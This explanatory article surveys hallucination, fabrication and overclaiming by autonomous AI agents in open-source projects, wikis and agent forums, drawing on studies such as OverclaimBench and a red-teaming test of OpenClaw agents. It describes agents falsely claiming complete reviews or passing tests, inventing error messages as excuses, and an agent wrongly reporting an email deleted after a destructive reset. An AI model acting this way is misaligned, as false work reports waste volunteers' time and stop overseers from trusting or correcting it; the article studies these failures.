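# Hallucination and Fabricated Claims by Autonomous AI Agents in Open Collaborative Settings

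## What are autonomous agents, and where do they work alongside people?

An autonomous agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out many steps without a person approving each one. The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. The person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent is called its operator.

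Since early 2026, operators have sent such agents into places that strangers share, such as software projects, wikis, inboxes, and chat forums. Most of the people there never agreed to work with an agent. Some agents have done useful work, but others have invented facts, claimed to have done work they had not, misread the rules of the community they joined, or continued after someone told them to stop.

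### The agent loop

Much of this history involves one harness, OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger wrote as a hobby project under the name Clawdbot. It is free, runs on the operator's own computer, and works with whichever company's model the operator picks. In February 2026, Steinberger's *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* announced a move to OpenAI and a plan to hand the project to a foundation. By August, Cochran (2026) was calling it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

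*Agent loop*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, describes what happens in a single run. Suppose the operator has asked the agent to fix a bug in how a program handles dates.

1. The message arrives, and the harness opens a session for it. A timer can start a run just as well as a person can.
2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: OpenClaw's own base instructions, descriptions of the available skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs), the operator's files and the conversation so far. Anything outside the context is invisible to the model, apart from what it absorbed in training.
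3. The model reads the context and produces either a reply in plain words or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
4. The harness checks the form of the request, carries it out, trims the result if it is too long, and adds it to the context. Then the model runs again. A long job may go round steps 3 and 4 hundreds of times before a final reply comes out.
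5. The harness saves a transcript to disk. Along the way the agent may also have written notes for later sessions.

In step 3, the plain words don't have to agree with the tool calls. A model can write "I ran the tests" even if the harness never received a command to run them. OpenClaw's developers have had to handle cases where the model prints a complete tool call as ordinary text, so nothing runs. The harness can then prompt the model once for a proper call. If the model prints text again, the harness shows a failure, where it might otherwise have silently reported success.

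### Persona, memory, schedule and accounts

The main difference between one OpenClaw agent and another is a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists these files, and the harness copies their contents into the context when a session begins. The persona file, SOUL.md, describes who the agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to hold opinions, to look things up before asking, and to check before taking any public action that nobody requested. It also invites the agent to rewrite the file, as long as it tells the user. The default version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, which holds operating instructions, lets the agent read, search and organise freely but says it should ask before sending an email or posting in public.

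These are sentences in a prompt, and they affect the agent's behavior only to the extent that the model follows them. An operator can delete them in seconds, and the agent can edit them too.

Memory works through files as well, because the model starts every session blank. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a file called MEMORY.md, which holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated daily notes, which hold the detail. Each new session loads MEMORY.md and the notes for today and yesterday. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, the harness prompts the agent to save whatever seems important, then replaces the conversation with a summary. A background job later adds some of the daily notes to MEMORY.md. If that file exceeds its size limit, the model sees only a shortened copy. An agent's knowledge of last week is therefore a summary of a summary, largely in its own words,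 and nothing in the notes distinguishes mistakes from facts.

In the version current in February 2026, the harness also started the agent every 30 minutes with a prompt to go through a checklist and act on anything that needed attention. This mechanism was called the heartbeat. Separate timed jobs ran at set hours. Later versions fold the heartbeat into ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, but setup still creates one proactive check that runs every half hour by default.

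Finally, an agent needs accounts to deal with anyone other than its operator. A benign case is Kip, an agent that runs on a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) for Ben Welsh. It has its own GitHub account, a blog and a role on OpenClaw's chat server. Kip wrote in *The Clawtributor* (2026) that its first accepted contribution to OpenClaw stopped long names from running into the next column of a settings page. Four more proposals were waiting for review. Many agents don't name their operator, but Kip's post names Welsh at the bottom of the page.

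As of early 2026, such agents do less on their own than the word "autonomous" suggests. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents that had email, chat and full command-line access. People initiated most of what the agents did. The agents rarely used the scheduling tools to pursue a goal of their own, even when told to act autonomously, and they tended to come back and ask for detailed instructions. This was partly due to bugs, since scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents could act without approval at each step, but a person may still have chosen the goal, which matters when deciding who was at fault for a failure.

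### From pasted text to unsupervised agents

Open-source projects already had a problem with machine-written contributions before autonomous agents arrived. A person would ask a chatbot for a patch or a bug report and paste in the answer. It might be wrong, but somebody had at least read the page they were posting on, and reviewers could question them. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), written by a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib after an agent attacked him in a blog post, dates the change to the weeks around the release of OpenClaw and the agent forum Moltbook. Operators gave their agents a personality, started them, and came back a week later to see what had happened. No company could switch the agents off centrally, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

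### The places where agents meet people

A code repository holds a software project's files and their full history. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Neither changes the program by itself. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, read pull requests and either merge them into the project or close them. They also set the conditions for considering a pull request. Matplotlib, for instance, requires a human who can show that they understand the change.

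A bug tracker is a list of reported faults. GitHub issues serve as one, while some large projects run a separate system and take reports of security flaws through a private channel, sometimes with a cash reward known as a bug bounty. The reporter claims that a fault exists, and the maintainers decide whether it is real, how serious it is and who will fix it. To decide, they often need to ask the reporter questions.

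Wikis publish changes before review, whereas a pull request is reviewed before it is merged. On Wikipedia, the best-known wiki, most edits appear at once, and other editors undo them afterwards if they object. A false sentence therefore stays live until somebody notices it. Each article has a talk page where editors argue over its content until they reach rough agreement. Administrators can lock a page or block an account, but they have no special say over what the article should contain. Automated accounts need approval before they start editing.

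On a chat server, such as one on Discord, the owner and moderators control who can join, which channels members can see and who gets removed, but nobody decides whether a message is true. A display name also doesn't prove who is speaking, which is a particular problem for an agent that takes instructions by chat. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents they tested carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 email records. Some servers and chat rooms have several agents, as in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat.

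The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only agents post, comment and vote, in communities called submolts, while people watch. According to the software developer Simon Willison, an operator enrols an agent by sending it a link to a file of instructions, which the agent then installs. Schlicht left most of the running of the site to his own bot. Mediafax's *Moltbook* cites an NBC News interview in which he explained that the bot welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and banned accounts. An agent therefore also moderated the site for a while. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook.

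TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports the site's claim that it had about 2.8 million registered agents by the time of the sale, but Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found roughly 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, noted that some people appeared to be posing as AI, and TechRadar cites a CNBC report that people prompted much of the posting. For several days, a badly configured database also let anyone impersonate any agent on the site. A striking Moltbook post is therefore weak evidence of what agents do without human direction.

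### Four words for a false report

The agent that was fixing the date bug has now opened a pull request and is describing its testing to the maintainers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A statement that a model presents as fact although nothing it has seen or done supports it, whatever the cause | The agent ran a test, and writes that the project runs the same test before every release. It never looked at how the project makes releases. |
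| Fabrication | A hallucination that supplies specific invented material, such as a quotation, a log or a person | The agent writes that it ran the test and pastes in a log with a running time and a count of passes. No tool ever returned that log. |
| Overclaiming | Reporting more work, testing or success than the agent's own record of actions shows | The agent ran one test out of forty, and writes that the full set passes. |
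| Deception | Conduct that works by causing a false belief in someone; whether the agent intended it is a separate question | The test failed. The agent deletes it, runs the others, and writes that every test in the project passes. The maintainer takes this to mean that the fix works, and merges it. |

The terms overlap. The pasted log is both a fabrication and an overclaim, and if a maintainer merges the change because of it, it is also a deception. In the last example, however, the agent's statement is true. We can identify a fabrication or an overclaim by comparing the statement with the transcript, but to identify a deception we have to look at what the other person came to believe and what followed from it. None of this requires a view on what happens inside the model. Likewise, when Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, they mean only its visible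 behaviour and what it reported about itself.

### What changes in a shared space

When a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer in a private conversation, that person can ignore it. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent's false report followed an action that its owner had to repair. A researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under repeated pressure, it suggested resetting its whole email setup, checked that the researcher wanted this, did it, and reported the secret deleted. The owner then looked at the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had instead destroyed Ash's access to its own mail, which the owner had to set up again by hand.

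Ash had therefore acted on the false idea that a reset would remove the email, and this harmed a person who had not asked for the reset. The false idea also spread. The next day the owner told Ash to post about the previous day's events, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook under the motto "Nuclear options work". A day later the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information without authorisation. The accusation was partly false, because the deletion never took place. The other agent had probably read Ash's post, though the paper does not trace the link.

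Repositories and wikis also keep old versions by design, which is normally useful because people can see who changed what. But an invented log or an unfounded accusation then stays available to anyone who searches, including other agents, and a later reader may find the claim without the correction.

The heaviest burden is probably the time it takes to check agents' claims. A model can write "I ran the full test suite and it passes" in a second or so, but a maintainer who wants to check has to download the change, set up the right environment and run the suite. An imaginary security flaw is worse, because the reviewer has to follow the code far enough to be sure that the flaw isn't there. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that each report takes two to eight hours. A popular project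 used to receive two or three reports a week, which would take perhaps 4 to 24 hours of mostly unpaid time. Some projects now get hundreds at once. At the same rate, one hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty full working weeks.

The time maintainers spend reviewing reports for each real bug they find matters most to a project. If checking takes *c* hours per report and a share *p* of the reports are genuine, they spend *c*/*p* hours per real bug. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. Combined with Robinson's range, that means each real bug takes at least 40 hours of review at the low end and 160 at the high end. These figures are rough because the two estimates come from different people, Stenberg's predates the spread of OpenClaw, and an experienced reviewer can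 reject obviously bad reports in minutes. Still, it is clear that false reports greatly increase the review time per real bug. Stenberg closed curl's bounty programme, then reopened submissions a month later without paying rewards.

Refusing everything that agents send would take maintainers less work than checking it, but some of it is good. The security company Aisle used an agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much internet traffic depends on. When a fluent report arrives, it can be hard to tell whether the flaw it describes is real or imaginary. Robinson also noted that many submitters can no longer answer follow-up questions, so asking the reporter often doesn't help as it once did. The quickest way to check a claim about work done would be to read the session transcript, which shows what the agent ran and what came back. However, OpenClaw stores the transcript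 on the operator's machine, where the maintainer cannot see it.

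## Why does an agent state things that are not true?

The model generates an agent's false claims, so its training is the first place to look for a cause. Other causes arise while the agent is running. The request may be based on a mistake, the agent's own notes may be wrong, or its instructions may leave it no honest way to reply.

### Training and grading reward guesses

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this stage produces false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but a birthday follows no pattern, so the model can know it only if it appeared in the text. The paper reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only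 if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Take a set of true statements, mix in an equal number of random false ones, and count the model as accepting a statement when it gives it more than a certain probability. If the model misjudges a share *m* of the mixture, its error rate when it writes statements itself is at least

2*m* − *v*/*e* − *δ*

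Here *v* is the number of acceptable answers, *e* is the number of plausible wrong ones, and *δ* is a calibration error that this kind of training tends to keep small. Suppose the training text never mentions certain people's birthdays but normally answers such questions with a date. The model cannot distinguish the right date from a wrong one, so *m* is about 0.5. Each person has two acceptable answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so *v*/*e* is about 0.005. The bound is close to 1, which means the model will get nearly all of these birthdays wrong.

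The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many never appear. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in that text, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely invent a capital city, because capitals are mentioned often. A small software project has many facts that are written down once or never, such as which tests run before a release.

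The theory doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and papers, which usually get mentioned many times. One suggested explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and it does reduce false statements. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If that chance is 10%, for example, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points.

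A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen level of confidence. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.)

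| Confidence in the answer | Average score for guessing, no penalty | Average score for guessing, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 − 1.80 = −1.40 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0 |

A maintainer who thinks one false bug report does as much harm as three true ones do good would want agents to report a bug only when they are more than 75% sure. But it is the maintainer, not the agent, who loses hours checking false reports.

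Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software faults and scores only if its patch passes the project's tests. An agent that admits it couldn't find the fault therefore scores the same as one that submits a useless patch with a confident description.

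*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two small OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

In another test, four stronger models answered each question twice and gave an answer only if the two attempts agreed. This simple safeguard cut errors in all four, but the share of questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who watched only that number would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. At stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without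 the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

This shows that the usual scores favour guessing, but not how much guessing they have caused. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Their effect is indirect, because developers choose between training methods partly by the scores. The incentive applies to agents as well as chatbots. An agent with a search tool can look for the answer instead of guessing, but when the search finds nothing, the same grading again rewards a guess.

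### Requests that name things that do not exist

Sometimes the request already contains the falsehood. A person misremembers the name of a software package, or refers in an issue to a feature that nobody built, and the agent proceeds as if the package or feature existed.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) measured how often models notice that a request is impossible. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy, each with a note explaining why. Some named a package that nobody had published, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. For comparison, they slightly changed some of the requests to produce 91 that a model could satisfy. They tested 17 models that anyone can download, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Claude Opus 4.6 graded the 6,137 responses,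 and its verdicts matched human labels 94% of the time on a sample of 138.

On the impossible requests, 54% of responses contained code that relied on something that didn't exist, and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest were sound answers that had no need to refuse, such as those that corrected a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so a tendency to refuse too much elsewhere doesn't explain why they didn't refuse more of the impossible ones.

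The biggest factor was whether the request looked odd. Models accepted an invented package for npm, the public JavaScript registry, 94% of the time, but erred only 14% of the time when the request misspelled a real package's name. A misspelled name resembles one the model has seen often, so the model has a correct answer available. An invented name like "dotenv-vault-lite" only looks like hundreds of real ones. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted it, and the largest supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Another model attributed a different invented package to Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to check.

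About two thirds of the hallucinated responses had no warning. Another 19% included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still provided the code, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In 43%, the code would compile and run, and the falsehood was only in a comment, a name or the explanation. A project's automatic tests would let those through, so a maintainer would have to compare the description with what the code does.

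Models also hallucinated more often when a request was phrased as a routine job, such as writing an example for internal documentation (64%), than when it came from someone who claimed to be learning the language (43%). Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so differences in what was requested may explain part of the gap. The finding is still relevant to agents, because a harness that turns tickets into prompts will tend to phrase them as routine jobs.

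These percentages come from deliberately difficult requests. The npm figure is based on twelve prompts, with one response from each model, and the study left out the closed models from the leading companies. An agent can also look the name up, unlike a model that only writes a single answer.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how much looking things up helps. People often tell a coding agent to "clone" (download) a project by its name alone. The agent must then supply the full GitHub address, which includes the owner's account name. The researchers first asked six models for these addresses without giving them any tools, 100 times for each of 15 projects. The models named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025. The researchers believe the newer projects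 were missing from the models' training text, which fits the birthday argument.

The next test used Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web. Across 1,381 runs that produced a usable address, the address was right 93.4% of the time when the agent searched first and wrong 99.1% of the time when it didn't. The agent chose whether to search, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the facts were so new that it had little other way to find the answer.

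The agent skipped the search in about a third of those runs. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording, in ways an operator would struggle to predict. When told to "clone" a project, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 searched at least 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print the command to clone it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT-5.2 in none. Searching can also fail. For one project whose name clashed with another, about half the addresses were wrong, even with a phrasing that worked well elsewhere.

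### Placeholders and doubts that disappear from memory

Programmers often use placeholders. Someone building a web page might type in a fake customer called Jane Doe and replace her later. This works as long as they remember that she is fake, but an agent's memory may not preserve that fact.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents making things up in the AI Village, where they work towards shared goals over many sessions. OpenAI's o3, starting with an empty memory file, got stuck trying to open a Twitter account and proposed a made-up account name and password. When it had to create a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe, and when it couldn't find the data it was looking for, it made "synthetic" data. Tekofsky checked how often the agents invented material and later forgot that it was fake, and found that o3 stood out clearly. The post gives no counts, so the evidence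 is a set of examples chosen by someone who watched the agents closely.

The village's memory system makes such forgetting likely because, like OpenClaw's, it relies on repeated summaries. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent must stop and update its notes after 40 actions. During a session, an agent that notices a contradiction can check its action log, but after several rounds of summarizing, all that remains may be a line such as "I checked the document thoroughly", without any doubts the agent had at the time. If the agent finds a gap in the story in a later session, it may invent an explanation, which other agents can also adopt.

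The same thing happens to doubts about real information. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. In one test, both products rewrote every tentative remark about a person's role as a plain statement. A simpler system that stored the original wording did not do this to any of them.

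Kwon then tested how this affects decisions. In an invented workplace, someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice has administrator access. Alice later loses that access, but the agent never sees a message about it. Both products kept a note that stated, without qualification, that Alice had become an administrator. An agent using those notes wrongly approved 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their notes and the agent wrongly approved no requests. The errors occurred without any attempt to trick the system, which had stored a once-true remark without recording how old or certain it was.

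In a separate test, Kwon put differently worded notes directly into the prompt. When the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models approved 81% of requests, which was every request the false role would have allowed. Adding "probably", the word a summary is most likely to cut, reduced approvals to zero in two models and to between 24% and 40% in the other three. Kwon built these scenarios by hand and ran only a few of each, so they show the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

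A likely reason is that memory systems are designed to save space while keeping whatever will help answer later questions. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that this goal does not reward recording how certain a statement is. A system can therefore drop "I think" as padding when it shortens text. *FACTWASH* (2026) similarly criticizes two well-known memory designs because neither checks whether a stored note still contains what a reader would need to verify it.

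Once the doubt is gone, the agent may also stop looking for evidence that would correct the note. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent stores the note "API X failed" after a call to an outside service fails. The fault may have lasted only a minute, but the note makes the agent less likely to try again and learn that the service works. If the agent then tells a maintainer that the service is broken, its statement matches its notes but is false.

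An agent may also keep the correct fact and still not use it. Tekofsky found that the memory file of one village agent, Claude Opus 4.1, recorded both that a charity had rejected the agents' software and that the charity had validated it. In its emails to other organisations, the agent repeated the claim of validation, which came from another agent.

### Tasks that an agent can neither finish nor refuse

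An agent can also be given a task it can't do and instructions that forbid it to say why. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes one such case, from J.P. Morgan's deployment test of a banking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent had to withhold billing details until the customer entered a one-time password. It also had to stay in character, keep its rules secret and always try to help. A user without a password tried several tricks, then threatened that the agent's connection would "die". The agent replied with what looked like a Python error message, and did the same for the next two messages. It responded normally again when the user offered to provide the password.

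According to the paper, the errors were invented and no such exceptions existed anywhere in the system. The data has not been released, and the messages have the same form as those from a common Python tool for retrying failed calls, so a reader can't fully rule out a real fault. The memory addresses in the messages support the paper's account, because they contain the letter *w*, which isn't a valid digit in the hexadecimal system Python uses for them.

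The researchers built a test to see whether this would happen again. A controller blocked the agent from opening the billing page, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine levels of pressure, the researchers ruled out honest replies one at a time. At the first four levels, which covered 360 turns of conversation, the agent invented no obstacles. It avoided the problem in other ways, such as revealing data it held (62 times) or dropping its character (26 times).

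The agent began clearly fabricating claims after the researchers removed the billing data and started checking whether it stayed in character. Its instructions mentioned only a loading screen, but it told the customer about an "audit restriction", and later about a delayed hand-off between two computer systems. It invented obstacles in six of eight longer sessions at two of the higher levels, in 1 to 30 of the 60 turns per session.

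The paper also describes trials in which the agent received the real account balance partway through. The agent used the figure when it arrived early, before any fabrication, but ignored it and kept making excuses when it had already invented several. The paper suggests that admitting the truth would have meant contradicting the agent's earlier answers. But there were only six trials, each under different conditions, and at the highest levels the instructions forbade the agent to take back anything it had said.

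The prompts weaken the claim that the behaviour was spontaneous. Each level kept the instructions from the ones before, so by the time the agent began to fabricate, its prompt already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at excuses. The highest levels included fragments of error messages, which the agent completed. According to the paper, the simulated customer's instructions never mentioned system errors, but a sample printed in it asks whether the problem is "a 502 from the billing gateway". The full fake crash never happened again. The study shows that contradictory instructions can lead an agent to invent an excuse, but it used only GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and provides little evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary use.

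An agent can also blame an outside fault without any such pressure. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed software bugs for its difficulties in the AI Village, when it was failing to press the buttons correctly. The claim looks more like a wrong diagnosis than an excuse.

### What better models fix, and what the harness has to fix

Better models do less plain guessing. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and GPT-5-mini, for example, declines some questions instead of guessing. The placeholder habit also seems to depend on the model, since Tekofsky saw it in o3 and in none of the other agents.

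Models have improved less at recognising invented names. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, the smallest models hallucinated on 84% of theoretically impossible requests and the largest on 32%. For things that could plausibly exist but don't, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. The largest model tested accepted all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages. One model, MiniMax-M3, did much better on plausible names by reasoning at length, but on 28 of 361 requests it used up its output allowance before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't in any of these tests and may do better, but no model can learn from its training about a project that started after the training ended.

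An agent needs a tool that can look things up and a harness that makes sure it uses the tool. Spira and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, searched on only about 15% of its runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four of the six models searched much more often and were wrong at most 8% of the time. The two products ran different versions of Gemini, so the harness may not account for the whole difference. A harness could check every package name and address against the relevant registry before the agent uses it, instead of letting the agent decide whether to search.

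Contradictory instructions come from the operator or the harness. A more capable model might handle them more honestly, but Rodríguez and colleagues tested only one model, so there is no evidence either way. Their agent preferred an honest option when it had one, which suggests that agents should be allowed to say they can't help.

Whether doubt is lost in memory depends mostly on how the harness stores its notes. A larger context lets an agent keep more of the original conversation, but eventually some of it has to be left out. Labels are an unreliable substitute for the original wording. When Kwon marked a false note "unverified", two of the five models acted on it as before. When instructed not to trust the note at all, the models referred every decision to a human, even when the note was correct. A second source worked better. When Kwon gave three of the models an accurate staff directory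 to check, they made every decision correctly, even with the false note still in memory.

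## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Published rates range from under 1% to about 80%, and one model, Claude Fable 5, has rates near both ends. Most of the variation comes from which tasks the studies use, how strictly they define a false report, and which denominator they use.

### Checking a report against the log

To measure overclaiming, a researcher splits the agent's final report into separate claims and checks each one against the agent's action log and the files it left behind. Suppose the agent that was fixing the date bug ends with this report: "The bug was in the leap-year check. I corrected it and added a test for 29 February. The full test suite passes. I also read the three other files that use this function, and they need no changes."

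| Claim | What the log and files contain | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The bug was in the leap-year check | The agent opened that code and reproduced the error there | Yes |
| It corrected the check | An edit, still present in the final file | Yes |
| It added a test for 29 February | A new test in the test folder | Yes |
| The full test suite passes | One test command, which ran only the new test | No |
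| It read the three other files | No command that opened or searched them | No |

Two of the five claims have no supporting action. The full test suite may well pass, and the other files may need no changes, but the agent checked neither. An agent that fails at a task and reports the failure has not overclaimed. The final files matter because an agent sometimes undoes its own edit, and a researcher who stopped at the log entry for the edit would miss the reversal.

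The rate here would be 40% in a study that counts claims, but 100% in one that counts reports with at least one false claim.

Real reports are harder to judge. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the output line ending "No fixes applied", and reported "All clean". The checker can print that line alongside errors, so the researchers counted the claim as unfaithful. Another agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file was missing beforehand and the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted this claim because the command normally creates that file, but their automatic detector rejected it.

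### A test made of long reviews

It is easier to check whether an agent has read a file, because a program can search the log for the file's contents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test based on this check. The agent gets a folder of files and must write a one-page brief that also explains how it scoped the review. There are five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from 519 documents in a software team's backlog. The smallest folders hold 100 files. Nothing in the set-up is broken, the prompts don't encourage cheating, and each folder fits within the context window of all eight proprietary models tested.

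Eight models ran in their makers' command-line products, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

The definition of reading was lenient. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the context of the agent or one of its subagents (helpers an agent starts to do part of the work). A run that read every file could not count as an overclaim. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the other 774 runs. It received the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't read, then decided whether the report admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or falsely claimed a complete review.

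| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
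| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| All runs | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

The last column combines false claims with unmentioned gaps. So far, "overclaim" has meant only a false claim. By that narrower definition, agents overclaimed in 35.9% of all runs, or 52.8% of incomplete ones. The two measures differ most for Grok-4.6, which rarely claimed a complete review but usually did not mention the gap.

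Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of the payments service and added that this was "not a sample", though it had never opened 46 of them. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that 85 of them had never entered its context.

The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58% of them, compared with 32% in runs where it touched every file. It missed 77% in runs where it did not complete the review but told its readers so.

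The rates varied widely by task. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models that left a gap were no more likely to disclose it. Agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it.

A further experiment of 1,200 runs with six of the models either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 87% to 97% and reduced the number of incomplete runs from 342 to 195. Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, which Smyth and colleagues take as a sign that delegation doesn't improve honesty. But because fewer runs were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

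The researchers looked for conditions that would produce the behaviour, so these rates don't describe agents' work in general. They found that simpler collections of files did not produce it reliably. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

### False reports in ordinary coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. About 14,800 came from chat histories that developers had saved with a tool called SpecStory and published along with their code. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions whose developers had agreed to public logging.

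The study counted a failure only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted these episodes, with supporting quotations. A second pass by the same model removed nearly half of them, often because the developer had shown no dissatisfaction or because the alleged failure depended on something outside the log. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be real failures. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by type, and its labels matched the experts' 84% of the time on a sample of 100.

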